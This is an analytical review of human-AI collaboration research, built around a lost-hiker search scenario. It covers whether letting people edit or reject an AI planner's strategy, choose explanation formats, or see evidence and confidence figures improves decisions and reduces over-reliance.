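Designers should be wary of letting people make only small edits to a strategy. Such edits seem to win people over and do little damage, but the same finding shows how little control a system has to give people before they accept its strategy. In the lost-hiker example, the coordinator has to move 0.4 of weight from the valley to the ridge before the plan changes. Letting her move up to 0.3 might well persuade her to accept the strategy, but no change she could make would send anyone up the ridge.

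A tight limit also makes little sense if the coordinator knows something important that the system does not, because it restricts useful changes as well as mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues make an exception for this case, citing research in which large adjustments sometimes improved forecasts because the forecasters had extra information. But extra information was one of the main reasons for involving the coordinator.

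### Whether editing improves the plan

Several recent systems let people edit an AI agent's plan before and while it runs. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), for instance, lets a scientist and an AI agent write a plan together in a document and divide the steps between them. The most direct test so far of whether such edits improve plans had discouraging results.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried out one action for each main step. About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the agent started. Independently of this, about half could approve or correct each action as it happened. Three of the original plans were good and three had flaws. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5.

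| Task | Original plan | After editing, first group | After editing, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The second group could also correct the agent's actions later, but both groups had the same tools for editing the plan. The differences between the groups therefore give some idea of how noisy the ratings are.

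Editing significantly improved only the currency plan, made four others significantly worse, and had no clear effect on the credit card plan. Three plans already had the top rating and could not have improved, so the three flawed plans are the fairer test, and editing helped only one of them.

The currency plan put two transactions in one step, so the agent always skipped one and failed the task. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but most people missed the problem. When people could edit the plan, the success rate rose only from 0% to between 10% and 13%. Editing was also followed by a drop in success at setting the alarm, from 95% to 75%, among people who could not correct the agent's actions afterwards.

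People seem to have missed the flaws because the plans were tidy and plausible. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". For each flawed plan, no more than 27% of any group made a trust judgment that matched the plan's quality. When people edited the plans, they deleted steps (394 times) more often than they added them (183) or split them (126). They may have damaged the good plans by removing details that looked unnecessary but that the agent needed. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and left people less confident in the plan.

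Correcting the agent's actions gave somewhat better results. On the trip to Japan, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and the success rate rose from 6% to 23% when people could step in. People can probably see that an itinerary leaves out Kyoto more easily than they can see that a numbered plan will go wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests showing people the action that each step would lead to while they edit the plan. This idea suits goals and constraints well, because a planner can recompute the plan after every change and show the coordinator who would now go where.

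The study is limited by its use of GPT-3.5, which was already an old model, and by the one-action rule, which participants had only just learned and which partly caused the skipped transaction. More importantly, the written task contained everything relevant, so participants had no knowledge that the agent lacked. Trials in which coordinators correct a planner's plans during a mock disaster are closer to the conditions in which editing should be most useful.

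Better editing tools may not solve the problem. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues asked 13 people at an industry research laboratory to repair plans with two versions of a system. Both versions let people change steps by hand or ask for a new version of the whole plan. One also let them ask for changes to a selected part, and could merge or split steps for them. People made slightly better plans without these extra tools, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The merging and splitting tools did reduce mental effort.

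Participants usually asked for a broad change in words and then fixed the details by hand. They saw rewriting the whole plan as easy but risky, like rolling dice. As the session went on, they trusted the automatic tools more and checked the results less, and some eventually accepted any output that looked plausible. The sessions lasted between 70 minutes and nearly three hours, but a search can last all night, so a coordinator who edits carefully early in the evening may be accepting changes with little checking by midnight.

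### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

If people judge finished proposals with too little thought, a system could stop making them, as Miller suggests in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) under the name "evaluative AI". The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any of them. The user chooses which hypotheses to examine and when to stop, and the system gives her the evidence for and against each one.

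One way to measure the evidence is to compare how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. The weight of evidence e for a hypothesis h is:

weight = ln [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the coordinator's hypothesis is that the hiker is on the ridge, and the only alternative is that he is in the valley. His phone would connect to the valley mast 80% of the time from the valley and 40% of the time from the ridge, so the phone record has a weight of ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.7. The walker's report of seeing him near the top is six times as likely if he is on the ridge, so its weight is ln 6 = 1.8.

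If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the weights add up to 1.1. Starting from even odds, he is then three times as likely to be on the ridge as in the valley, which is a 75% chance. The coordinator can also see how the chance changes if she distrusts one piece of evidence. If the battery died at noon and the phone record is worthless, the chance rises to 86%. If the walker probably saw someone else, it falls to 33%.

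*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies this method to photographs of skin and shows a doctor the visual features that count for and against each possible diagnosis. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared the approach in two experiments with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. People who received evidence for and against the options made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation. They also over-relied on the AI less, but under-relied on it slightly more.

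This is the best experimental support for the fourth view, since people did better when they had to reach the conclusion themselves. But in the same experiments, people who received the evidence focused on it more than on their own background knowledge. That is a problem if the reason for involving the coordinator is what she knows. A list of evidence may lead her to overlook the eagles, just as a finished strategy would, unless the system also asks her what is missing from the list.

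Evidence about where the hiker is also determines only part of a strategy. It doesn't establish how much risk the coordinator's searchers should take or how many of them to save for the second day. And once she has concluded that he is probably on the ridge, somebody still has to turn that conclusion into goals and constraints that a planner can use. Evaluative AI may therefore work best as a first stage that helps her judge the facts before the system recommends a strategy.

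### When taking part costs more than it adds

A newcomer may have no strategy to contribute. Someone coordinating her first search might not know whether to cover one area thoroughly or several thinly, and if asked to describe her approach, she would only be guessing. Even people who know what they want can find it hard to say. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people struggled to turn their intentions into prompts for a language model and to predict what it would do. Answering a short questionnaire about concrete situations or reacting to a draft is easier than describing a strategy from scratch.

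A newcomer can know a lot about the case without knowing how to run a search. She may have spoken to the hiker's family, and she knows that two of her volunteers have to leave by ten. Mirsky and colleagues argue that people should be able to limit an agent's choices without specifying every action. She could do this by adding constraints, such as when the two volunteers must leave, and letting the system set the weights.

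Her taking part also delays the search, although the system could reduce the delay by starting on the steps that all the likely strategies share, such as driving everyone to the head of the valley, while she works on the rest. Agreeing on a strategy at the start might also spare her many questions later, and Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests for approval are a burden. But the idea that early effort saves more effort later is still mostly a hope.

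The most serious problem is that people's edits can spoil good strategies, and this problem grows as systems improve. Suppose a coordinator repairs 30% of the flawed strategies she receives and spoils 10% of the good ones. If half of the strategies are flawed, she repairs 15 out of every 100 and spoils 5. If the system improves until only 10 in 100 are flawed, she repairs 3 and spoils 9. If a repair gains about as much as a spoiled strategy loses, her editing now does more harm than good, even though she is as skilled as before.

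Her edits could still improve the plan if she has information that the system lacks, because a draft can be flawless given the system's facts and still be wrong given hers. Asking her for the facts behind an edit would therefore help. If she moves some weight to the ridge because of the walker's report, the system could add the report to its evidence, recalculate the chances and show her the new plan, so she would not need to guess how much weight to move. If she moves the weight because she would rather search both areas than gamble on one, there is no missing fact to add, and the system should change the weight as she asks.

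## Whether people do best with what they like best

If people do best with the strategies they like best, a recommender can aim for strategies that users find acceptable, and good results will follow. If they don't, its designers have to choose between giving the coordinator a strategy she likes and giving her one that will find the hiker sooner but that she may like less.

Dodeja and colleagues had participants rate the perceived fit of strategies they never played, so the study could not test whether people do best with the strategies they like best. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people both used and rated an explanation or an AI teammate.

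### The same rules in four formats

Tambwekar (2024), in *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions*, a doctoral dissertation, compared how useful people found an explanation with how much it helped them. In one experiment, 231 people online watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway and predicted what it would do next. The car followed a policy, which is a set of rules that determines what to do in every situation. Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats:

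- a decision tree, which is a branching diagram of questions that ends in actions
- text produced from the tree with a template
- simplified text, with plainer wording and indentation
- a program made of if–else statements

All four contained the complete rules, so differences in the results should come from the format.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four short clips, chose the car's next actions from five options after each clip, and said how confident they were. Next they received the explanation and answered the same four questions. Finally, they rated the explanation on usefulness, ease of use, trust, their attitude towards it and whether they would want to use it.

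Tambwekar combined the answers and the confidence ratings into a score. Let c be a participant's confidence in an answer, from 0.2 (not confident) to 1 (extremely confident), and let δ be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The score is the sum of cδ over the four questions after the explanation, minus the same sum before it. Here is an invented participant:

| Question | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
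|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, confidence 0.4 | Right, confidence 0.8 |
| 2 | Wrong, confidence 0.6 | Right, confidence 0.6 |
| 3 | Right, confidence 0.4 | Right, confidence 0.8 |
| 4 | Wrong, confidence 0.8 | Wrong, confidence 0.4 |
| Sum of cδ | −0.6 | 1.8 |

Her score is 1.8 − (−0.6) = 2.4. Half of that comes from getting the second question right, and the other half from being more confident in her right answers and less confident in her wrong one. It makes sense to reward this, because a coordinator who knows she is unsure can check before she sends anyone out.

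People who saw the tree did best. After the explanation, they got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people who saw the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people who saw the basic text. On the weighted score, people who saw the tree scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw the simplified text, and people who saw the program scored 1.4 points higher. All these differences were significant. But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001). One statement they rated was that the explanation would improve their performance, so they were partly misjudging what the prediction questions measured.

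The conflict between what people like and what they do best with is limited, because the evidence that they like simplified text better than a tree comes mainly from one of the five ratings. People rated the tree about as easy to use as the text, and trust did not differ significantly between formats. Each person also saw only one format, so nobody compared the tree and the text directly.

Tambwekar also reports that people with little computing experience gained more from the simplified text, relative to the tree (by 2.2 points) and the program (by 1.4). For these people, the tree's advantage over simplified text probably shrank rather than reversed. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience. If the other 185 had scored 2.2 points higher with simplified text, the 46 would have had to score about 21 points higher with the tree to produce its overall lead of 2.5, and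 two scores can differ by at most 16. If the 2.2 points are instead subtracted from the tree's overall lead, inexperienced people did about equally well with both formats.

Simplified text may therefore be a reasonable choice on both counts for a coordinator who has never programmed. People with more computing experience also rated text less favourably relative to programs, so people's ratings partly reflected what worked for them.

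A more general question, whether participants learned better from pictures or from words, was less useful. Their answers had no significant effect on how well they predicted or how they rated the explanation.

The experiment also showed that people's ratings of an explanation can depend on things unrelated to it. In the opening video, some participants saw the car reach a finish line and others saw it crash, though it followed the same policy both times. Those who saw it succeed had a significantly better attitude towards the explanation (p < 0.05), but they did not predict the car's behaviour any better. Similarly, a coordinator whose last search ended well may like the next strategy without understanding it.

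Designers may not have to choose between the format people like and the one that works. In an earlier version of this study, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) ask whether people would rather learn to use a helpful explanation or have the system adapt it to them. They expect most people to prefer the adapted one. But their participants spent less than twenty minutes on the whole survey, whereas search coordinators train for their job. An hour with decision trees might change both how well coordinators use them and how much they like them.

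### Balancing what people like with what helps them

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that tries to give people the explanations they like unless a person is likely to make a mistake. Tambwekar also worked on it, and the dissertation describes it too.

They began with an experiment in which 30 people directed a self-driving car through a simulated city full of roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree, or a picture that highlighted parts of the scene. About 30% of the time, it suggested the opposite of the best direction. When it did, the explanation contained a sign of the error, such as a reference to the weather, which the researchers had taught participants to look for.

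People liked sentences best and trees least. They also accepted significantly less bad advice with sentences than with pictures (p = 0.002), so the most popular format was also a good one in this task. However, they made fewer mistakes in a row with trees than with sentences or pictures, even though trees took longest to read. Perhaps a tree makes it easier to see what one has just missed. When the researchers grouped people by favourite format, they found no sign that people did best with their favourite, although 30 people is a small number for this kind of comparison.

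The balancing system keeps two sets of probabilities for each person. The first, P, favours formats that she likes, judging by whether she says after each junction that she would like to see more explanations of that kind. The second, T, favours formats with which she has taken the right turns. The system then mixes them:

chance of showing a format = λP + (1 − λ)T

To set λ, a neural network predicts which way she will turn. If it gives the right turn a probability of 0.8, then λ is 0.8 and her preferences count for most. If it gives a wrong turn a probability of 0.8, then λ is 0.2 and the system mostly goes by what has worked. For example, suppose she likes sentences but makes fewer mistakes with trees:

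| | Sentence | Picture | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she likes (P) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| What works for her (T) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Mix when she will probably be right (λ = 0.8) | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mix when she will probably be wrong (λ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Sixty people took part in the second experiment. Each used the balancing system for three trips and one of four alternatives for another three. Tambwekar reports these differences:

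| Alternative | Performance compared with balancing | Ratings compared with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Random formats | Accepted more bad advice (p = 0.03) | Less sense that the system respected their preferences (p = 0.04) |
| Only what people like | Accepted more bad advice (p = 0.02) and took longer routes (p = 0.04) | More positive answers during the trips (p = 0.02) |
| Only what works | No significant difference | No significant difference |
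| Only sentences | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People gave more positive answers at the junctions when using the system based only on their preferences, but they also made more mistakes with it. So a designer who relied on those answers would have picked the worse system.

When people wrote about the two systems afterwards, their opinions seemed to lean the other way. They tended to think the balancing system had respected their preferences better, even though it had overridden them more often. They also spoke well of the system that ignored their preferences and went only by what worked. Tambwekar suggests that people cared most about reaching their destination. If so, a rating given after a task may partly reflect how well the task went, and that doesn't help a coordinator who has to approve a strategy before the search.

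With 60 people and four alternatives, each comparison probably involved only about 15 people. Tambwekar concludes from the last row of the table that the balancing system will do no worse than the best single format in a new task, but these groups are too small to support that conclusion.

The system also has to know which turn is right to set λ. This was possible in the experiment because a route planner had the full map and the researchers added the bad advice on purpose. In a search, a system that knew the hiker's location could give it to the coordinator directly, so balancing would be unnecessary. Balancing could still be useful in a training exercise, where the organisers know where they hid the person. The system could learn which explanations each coordinator uses well and use only those in a real search.

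### Choosing one's own explanations

Tambwekar's final experiment returned to Risk and tested whether people learn more from explanations they choose themselves. An assistant compared each player's moves with those that its own hand-written rules would have made. When they differed, it responded only after the player had moved, so that nobody could follow its advice without thinking. There were five versions of the assistant:

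- It suggested another move, and the player could choose one of four kinds of explanation.
- It suggested another move and chose the kind of explanation itself, favouring kinds that the player had seen in tasks that went well.
- It suggested another move and always offered a full diagram of how it had reached its decision.
- It suggested another move without explaining it.
- It only said that it would have done something else.

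After four tasks with the assistant, players took over a game in progress and tried to win it alone within 15 turns. They scored between 0 and 1 if they won and between −1 and 0 if they lost, depending on how long it took.

Players who had chosen their explanations, or whose assistant had chosen for them, did significantly better in this last game than players whose assistant had only disagreed (p < 0.05). But the assistant that only disagreed also gave no suggestions, so the result does not show that tailoring the explanations helped. Players with either tailored version also improved more between the earlier tasks and the last game than players with the other three versions, but the differences only approached significance (p < 0.07 when players chose, p < 0.08 when the assistant did). Tambwekar writes that tailored explanations can "comprehensively improve" people's planning, which overstates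 this evidence. Neither way of choosing had a clear advantage over the other.

Players' ratings distinguished between the assistants less well than their results did. Players gave both the full diagram and the version that let them choose significantly higher ratings for usefulness, ease of use, attitude and intention to use than they gave mere disagreement. These ratings distinguished assistants that helped from one that didn't, but they did not show which versions may have taught players more.

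How often people opened the explanations would also have been a misleading measure. Players who did well in the first two tasks opened significantly more of them later (p < 0.01). The explanations may have helped these players, or doing well may have made them more willing to read. Struggling players, who probably had the most to learn, opened fewer.

Players also gave up on the explanations easily. They wanted shorter ones that took account of the strategy they were already following. This is reasonable, since advice on how to win by attacking is not much use to someone trying to hold a continent. In a search, the coordinator and the system would have to agree on a strategy before an explanation of any single move made much sense to her.

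### Liking an AI teammate

Researchers have also studied what people like in an AI partner, often using the card game Hanabi. Players work together but cannot see their own cards, so they depend on each other's hints. In 2021, Siu and colleagues found that people preferred a partner that followed hand-written rules to one that had learned the game by itself.

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes the same split. By then, learning programs slightly outperformed rule-based ones, but people still thought the rule-based programs were better teammates. Programmers had built the rule-based programs around conventions that human players use, while most of the learning programs had been trained by playing with copies of themselves. People may have preferred the rule-based partners because a hint that follows a familiar convention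 is easier to understand.

More recent experiments also find that results are a poor guide to what people like. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people played Hanabi with various AI partners. The team's final score predicted how much they liked a partner less well than other measures of its behaviour, including some that the researchers calculated from games between AI programs alone. Designers might therefore be able to predict whether people will like a partner before anyone has played with it, but they could not assume that the best-liked partner would lead to the highest score.

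*Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that people's choice between AI partners did not depend significantly on how well the partner performed, or even on how well they thought it performed. However, one partner that took account of what the person was doing did as well for the team as one designed purely for performance, and sometimes better. Participants also seemed to prefer to take the lead, which suggests that a coordinator might like a system more if it left the important decisions to her.

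People can also prefer one partner even when their results are the same with either. In a study in the conference proceedings *UMAP '25* (2025), 60 people played a memory game with a robot's help. One version of the robot tried to work out what the player believed and intended, while another responded with empathy. Players did equally well with both but rated the empathetic robot as more socially intelligent.

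When results are equal, there is no reason to deny people the partner they like. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) goes further and argues that a good partnership should satisfy people's preferences as well as perform well. It points out that in low-stakes settings, those preferences may be the main reason to involve a person at all. That makes sense for a game played for fun, but in a search, where the hiker suffers most from a worse result, there is much less room to trade results for enjoyment.

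Better questionnaires will help researchers measure enjoyment and cooperation more precisely. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops two scales, one for how cooperative a partner seems and one for how much working with it feels like teamwork. Its data come from 409 people, of whom 94 played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based program and a program that had learned the game. The scales could show why people accept one partner and not another, but someone can feel part of a good team and still be wrong about what her partner will do next.

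### Testing whether a strategy is interpretable

A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a recommended strategy is interpretable, although it may show that the coordinator would accept the strategy. Questions with right answers are a better test of interpretability, and a planner can supply the answers.

For the strategy in the lost-hiker example, which favoured the valley because of the phone record, a test might include these questions:

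- Will anyone search the ridge today? (No. The best plan sends everyone to the valley.)
- Would the plan change if you moved 0.3 of weight from the valley to the ridge? (No, but it would if you moved 0.5.)
- Would the system still recommend this strategy without the phone record?

The first two questions test whether she knows what the strategy will lead to, and the third tests whether she knows why the system proposed it. Researchers could find the answer to the third by running the system again without the record. Tambwekar's questions about the car tested only the first kind of knowledge, so a person could have answered them well by learning what the car does but not why.

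Participants in that experiment answered the same questions about the same clips twice, so some of their improvement may have come from a second look. A good test would also use new situations in the second round, to better measure understanding, and include a group that receives no explanation, to measure how much people improve through practice.

The test should also weight mistakes by how serious they are, for example by how much worse the search would go if the coordinator acted on them. If she is wrong about which of two teams will search a stream, the error is small. If she thinks someone is searching the ridge when nobody is, she may tell the hiker's family so and turn down a helicopter.

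Replacing these questions with a request to describe how the system works would be a mistake. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024) tested a redesign of an AI system's explanations, meant to suit people with different ways of solving problems. Among 69 participants, those who used the new version engaged more with the explanations and understood significantly better how the system worked. To the researchers' surprise, they were no better at predicting what it would do. A coordinator might likewise correctly explain that the planner adds up weighted goals, but still expect the ridge's low weight to be enough for the planner to send somebody there.

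Ratings would still be useful once such a test existed. Designers could try several ways of presenting a strategy, drop those that leave coordinators unable to answer the questions, and let each coordinator choose the one she likes best from the rest. If they had dropped her favourite, they could try to improve it or train her to use another.

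## Whether understanding a strategy helps people reject a bad one

Being able to reject a strategy helps the coordinator protect the hiker only if the coordinator rejects bad strategies more often than good ones. Understanding a strategy should help her do that. Researchers have tested this many times with simpler kinds of AI advice, and explanations have often made people accept more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

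### Explanations that persuade

In many early studies, people made more accurate decisions with an AI that explained its advice than they did alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their accuracy. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, so they would have done even better by accepting all of its suggestions.

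Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Across their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases from the review or a short argument for the answer.

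On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with an explanation as well. Explanations brought no significant improvement in any of the three tasks. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, losing about 10 percentage points when it is wrong cancels a gain of 2 points when it is right. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help.

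The researchers also tested a version that gave arguments for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one, and a coordinator who rejects a bad strategy may similarly replace it with a worse one of her own.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

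Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people were treating explanations as a general sign of the AI's competence instead of thinking about them. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Researchers call these requirements cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think for themselves. The table shows the results for questions the AI got wrong.

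| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think significantly reduced over-reliance, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI when the AI was wrong. Across all questions, those made to think chose the right ingredient about as often as those who saw the explanation at once (57% and 56%). They must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, probably because they also rejected some good advice.

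Participants rated the systems that made them think as more complex. Those who trusted a system more, or said they would like to use it often, tended to do worse when it was wrong. Here too, ratings would have been a poor guide for a designer.

A planning system could apply the idea by asking the coordinator which area she would search first, then showing its strategy. Answering takes seconds, much less time than writing her own strategy, and gives her something to compare the proposal with. It is unknown whether such a small question would be enough.

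### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a sensible response to the effort of checking advice. People check when the likely benefit is worth that effort, and many explanations take as long to check as answering the original question.

Researchers used mazes to test whether an explanation helps people reject an AI's wrong suggestion. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was the real way out. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50) but made no clear difference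 in the small or medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too.

People can find the exit of a small maze about as quickly as they can check the path. Finding the exit of a large maze is slow, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is still fairly quick. Later studies in the series, which involved 731 people in total, fit this account, with people over-relying less when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned them more money.

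The choice can be written as a rough calculation. Let p be the chance that a strategy is bad, L the time a bad strategy would waste, c the share of bad strategies that a check would catch, and v the time the check takes. If we ignore good strategies that she might reject by mistake, checking is worthwhile when:

v < p × c × L

Suppose one strategy in five is bad and a bad one wastes 60 minutes. Even a perfect check then saves at most 12 minutes on average. If working out a strategy from scratch takes 40 minutes, the coordinator does better to accept the recommendation without checking it than to repeat the planner's work. An explanation makes checking worthwhile if it lets her do it in five minutes, but not if checking still takes twenty, however accurate the explanation is.

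This supports Fok and Weld's argument that explanations improve decisions when they let people verify the advice. Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations allowed this. The explanations did in only five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The team managed this in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because they assigned people to the explanations at random.

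A failed check does not always mean the advice is wrong. In the maze, a path that crosses a wall shows the AI's reasoning is faulty, but the exit it chose could still be right. The hiker may be in the valley even if the phone record that placed him there is worthless. If the coordinator rejects the strategy for that reason, she still has to decide where to search.

The effort of checking cannot fully explain why people accept bad suggestions either. Buçinca and colleagues' participants could see a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. When its suggestion was wrong, the most important ingredient was missing from the list, and comparing the list with the photograph would have taken only a moment. Most people still accepted the bad suggestion or chose another wrong ingredient. A quick check does not help people who have no reason to think of making it, which may be why asking them to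 think first had some effect.

### People and AI together

Letting people choose whether to accept an AI's advice is valuable if they use that choice to correct the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

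The combination did better than both the person and the AI when people were the stronger party (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One of the experiments they discuss used the same design for two tasks on which the AI was equally accurate:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

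Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, a novice coordinator may gain the most from a recommendation but be the least able to reject a bad one. The right to reject recommendations would then protect her less than it protects an experienced coordinator.

The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the task. It was negative when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and significantly higher when they created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19), though this second effect was not significantly above zero. Accepting or rejecting a finished strategy is a choice between fixed options, while writing one with the system is closer to creation. The results therefore somewhat support the view that people should help make the strategy, but only 34 of the 370 came from creative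 tasks.

Better AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

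This time, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations (p = 0.002). But the gain is measured against people working alone, so people could have gained more because they accepted more advice from an AI that was better than they were, as in the early studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

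### Telling people where the AI goes wrong

An AI can also help people by showing them which of its recommendations need checking. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had 272 people judge whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a program that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its prediction, and some also learned its overall accuracy. Others saw its confidence in each prediction or its accuracy on similar individuals.

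To produce this last figure, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the program would make mistakes. The tree sorted individuals into groups, and participants saw how often the program was right about the individual's group. For example, they might see that the program was right about 82.5% of similar people.

Participants who worked alone averaged 78.0%, and those who saw only the program's prediction averaged 79.0%. Those who also saw the program's confidence averaged 82.5%, and those who also saw its accuracy on similar people averaged 81.5%. Both of these averages were significantly higher than the average for working alone, and slightly above the 80% that people could have scored by always following the program.

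The next table shows when people followed the program. It compares their odds of following it with the odds for people who saw only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| | With confidence | With accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Program wrong, low figure shown | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Program wrong, high figure shown | 2.8 | 1.9 |

All six differences were significant. The extra figure made people more willing to follow good predictions and helped them reject bad ones that came with a warning. When a bad prediction came with a reassuring figure, people followed it more than they would have with no figure. Across all the wrong predictions, neither display significantly reduced how often people followed the program. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy on similar people worked slightly better than the other display,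 but the difference was not significant.

The researchers had deliberately given half of the wrong predictions a reassuring figure. In practice, the balance would depend on how well a system can predict its own mistakes, and their decision tree did this correctly only 66% of the time. For a search planner, developers could run practice searches and report, for example, that its strategies beat experienced coordinators' plans in 80% of searches in clear weather but only 45% in fog. Fog raises p in the calculation above, so the coordinator would know a ten-minute check was worth making.

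People can also learn an AI's weaknesses from experience if the weaknesses are simple. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) had people decide whether to follow an AI that was always wrong about certain objects, such as small circles. One participant made most of her mistakes in about the first 45 rounds, before she worked out the rule. When the errors were partly random, so that the AI was sometimes right about objects that fit the rule and sometimes wrong about others, only about half of participants chose the best action, and they hardly improved with practice.

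A coordinator who runs five searches a year would need nine years to see 45 strategies, and the developers would have updated the planner many times by then. Bansal also found that an update that made the AI more accurate could make a team perform worse, because the AI now made mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust it. The developers should therefore tell the coordinator about new weaknesses after every update, even if the planner is better overall.

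### Advice from language models

Language models can explain almost any recommendation fluently, which makes the older results more worrying. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its right and its wrong answers. The review also reports that people over-relied less when answers cited sources or when wrong explanations contained inconsistencies, both of which give people something to check.

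The review describes another experiment, in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried displaying a permanent warning about relying on the AI, highlighting words the model was unsure about, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also became warier of good advice. In some versions, people also became more confident after making bad decisions.

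Even a rise in appropriate reliance can be ambiguous. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice based on more than one modality, or type of input. People relied on it appropriately in 61.8% of cases when they saw only its overall advice, 63.9% with an explanation added, and 66.9% with both an explanation and separate advice for each modality. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its advice would have scored 75%. The five-point rise could therefore come entirely from people accepting more advice. Testing whether explanations help people reject bad advice requires separate results for the cases where the AI was wrong.

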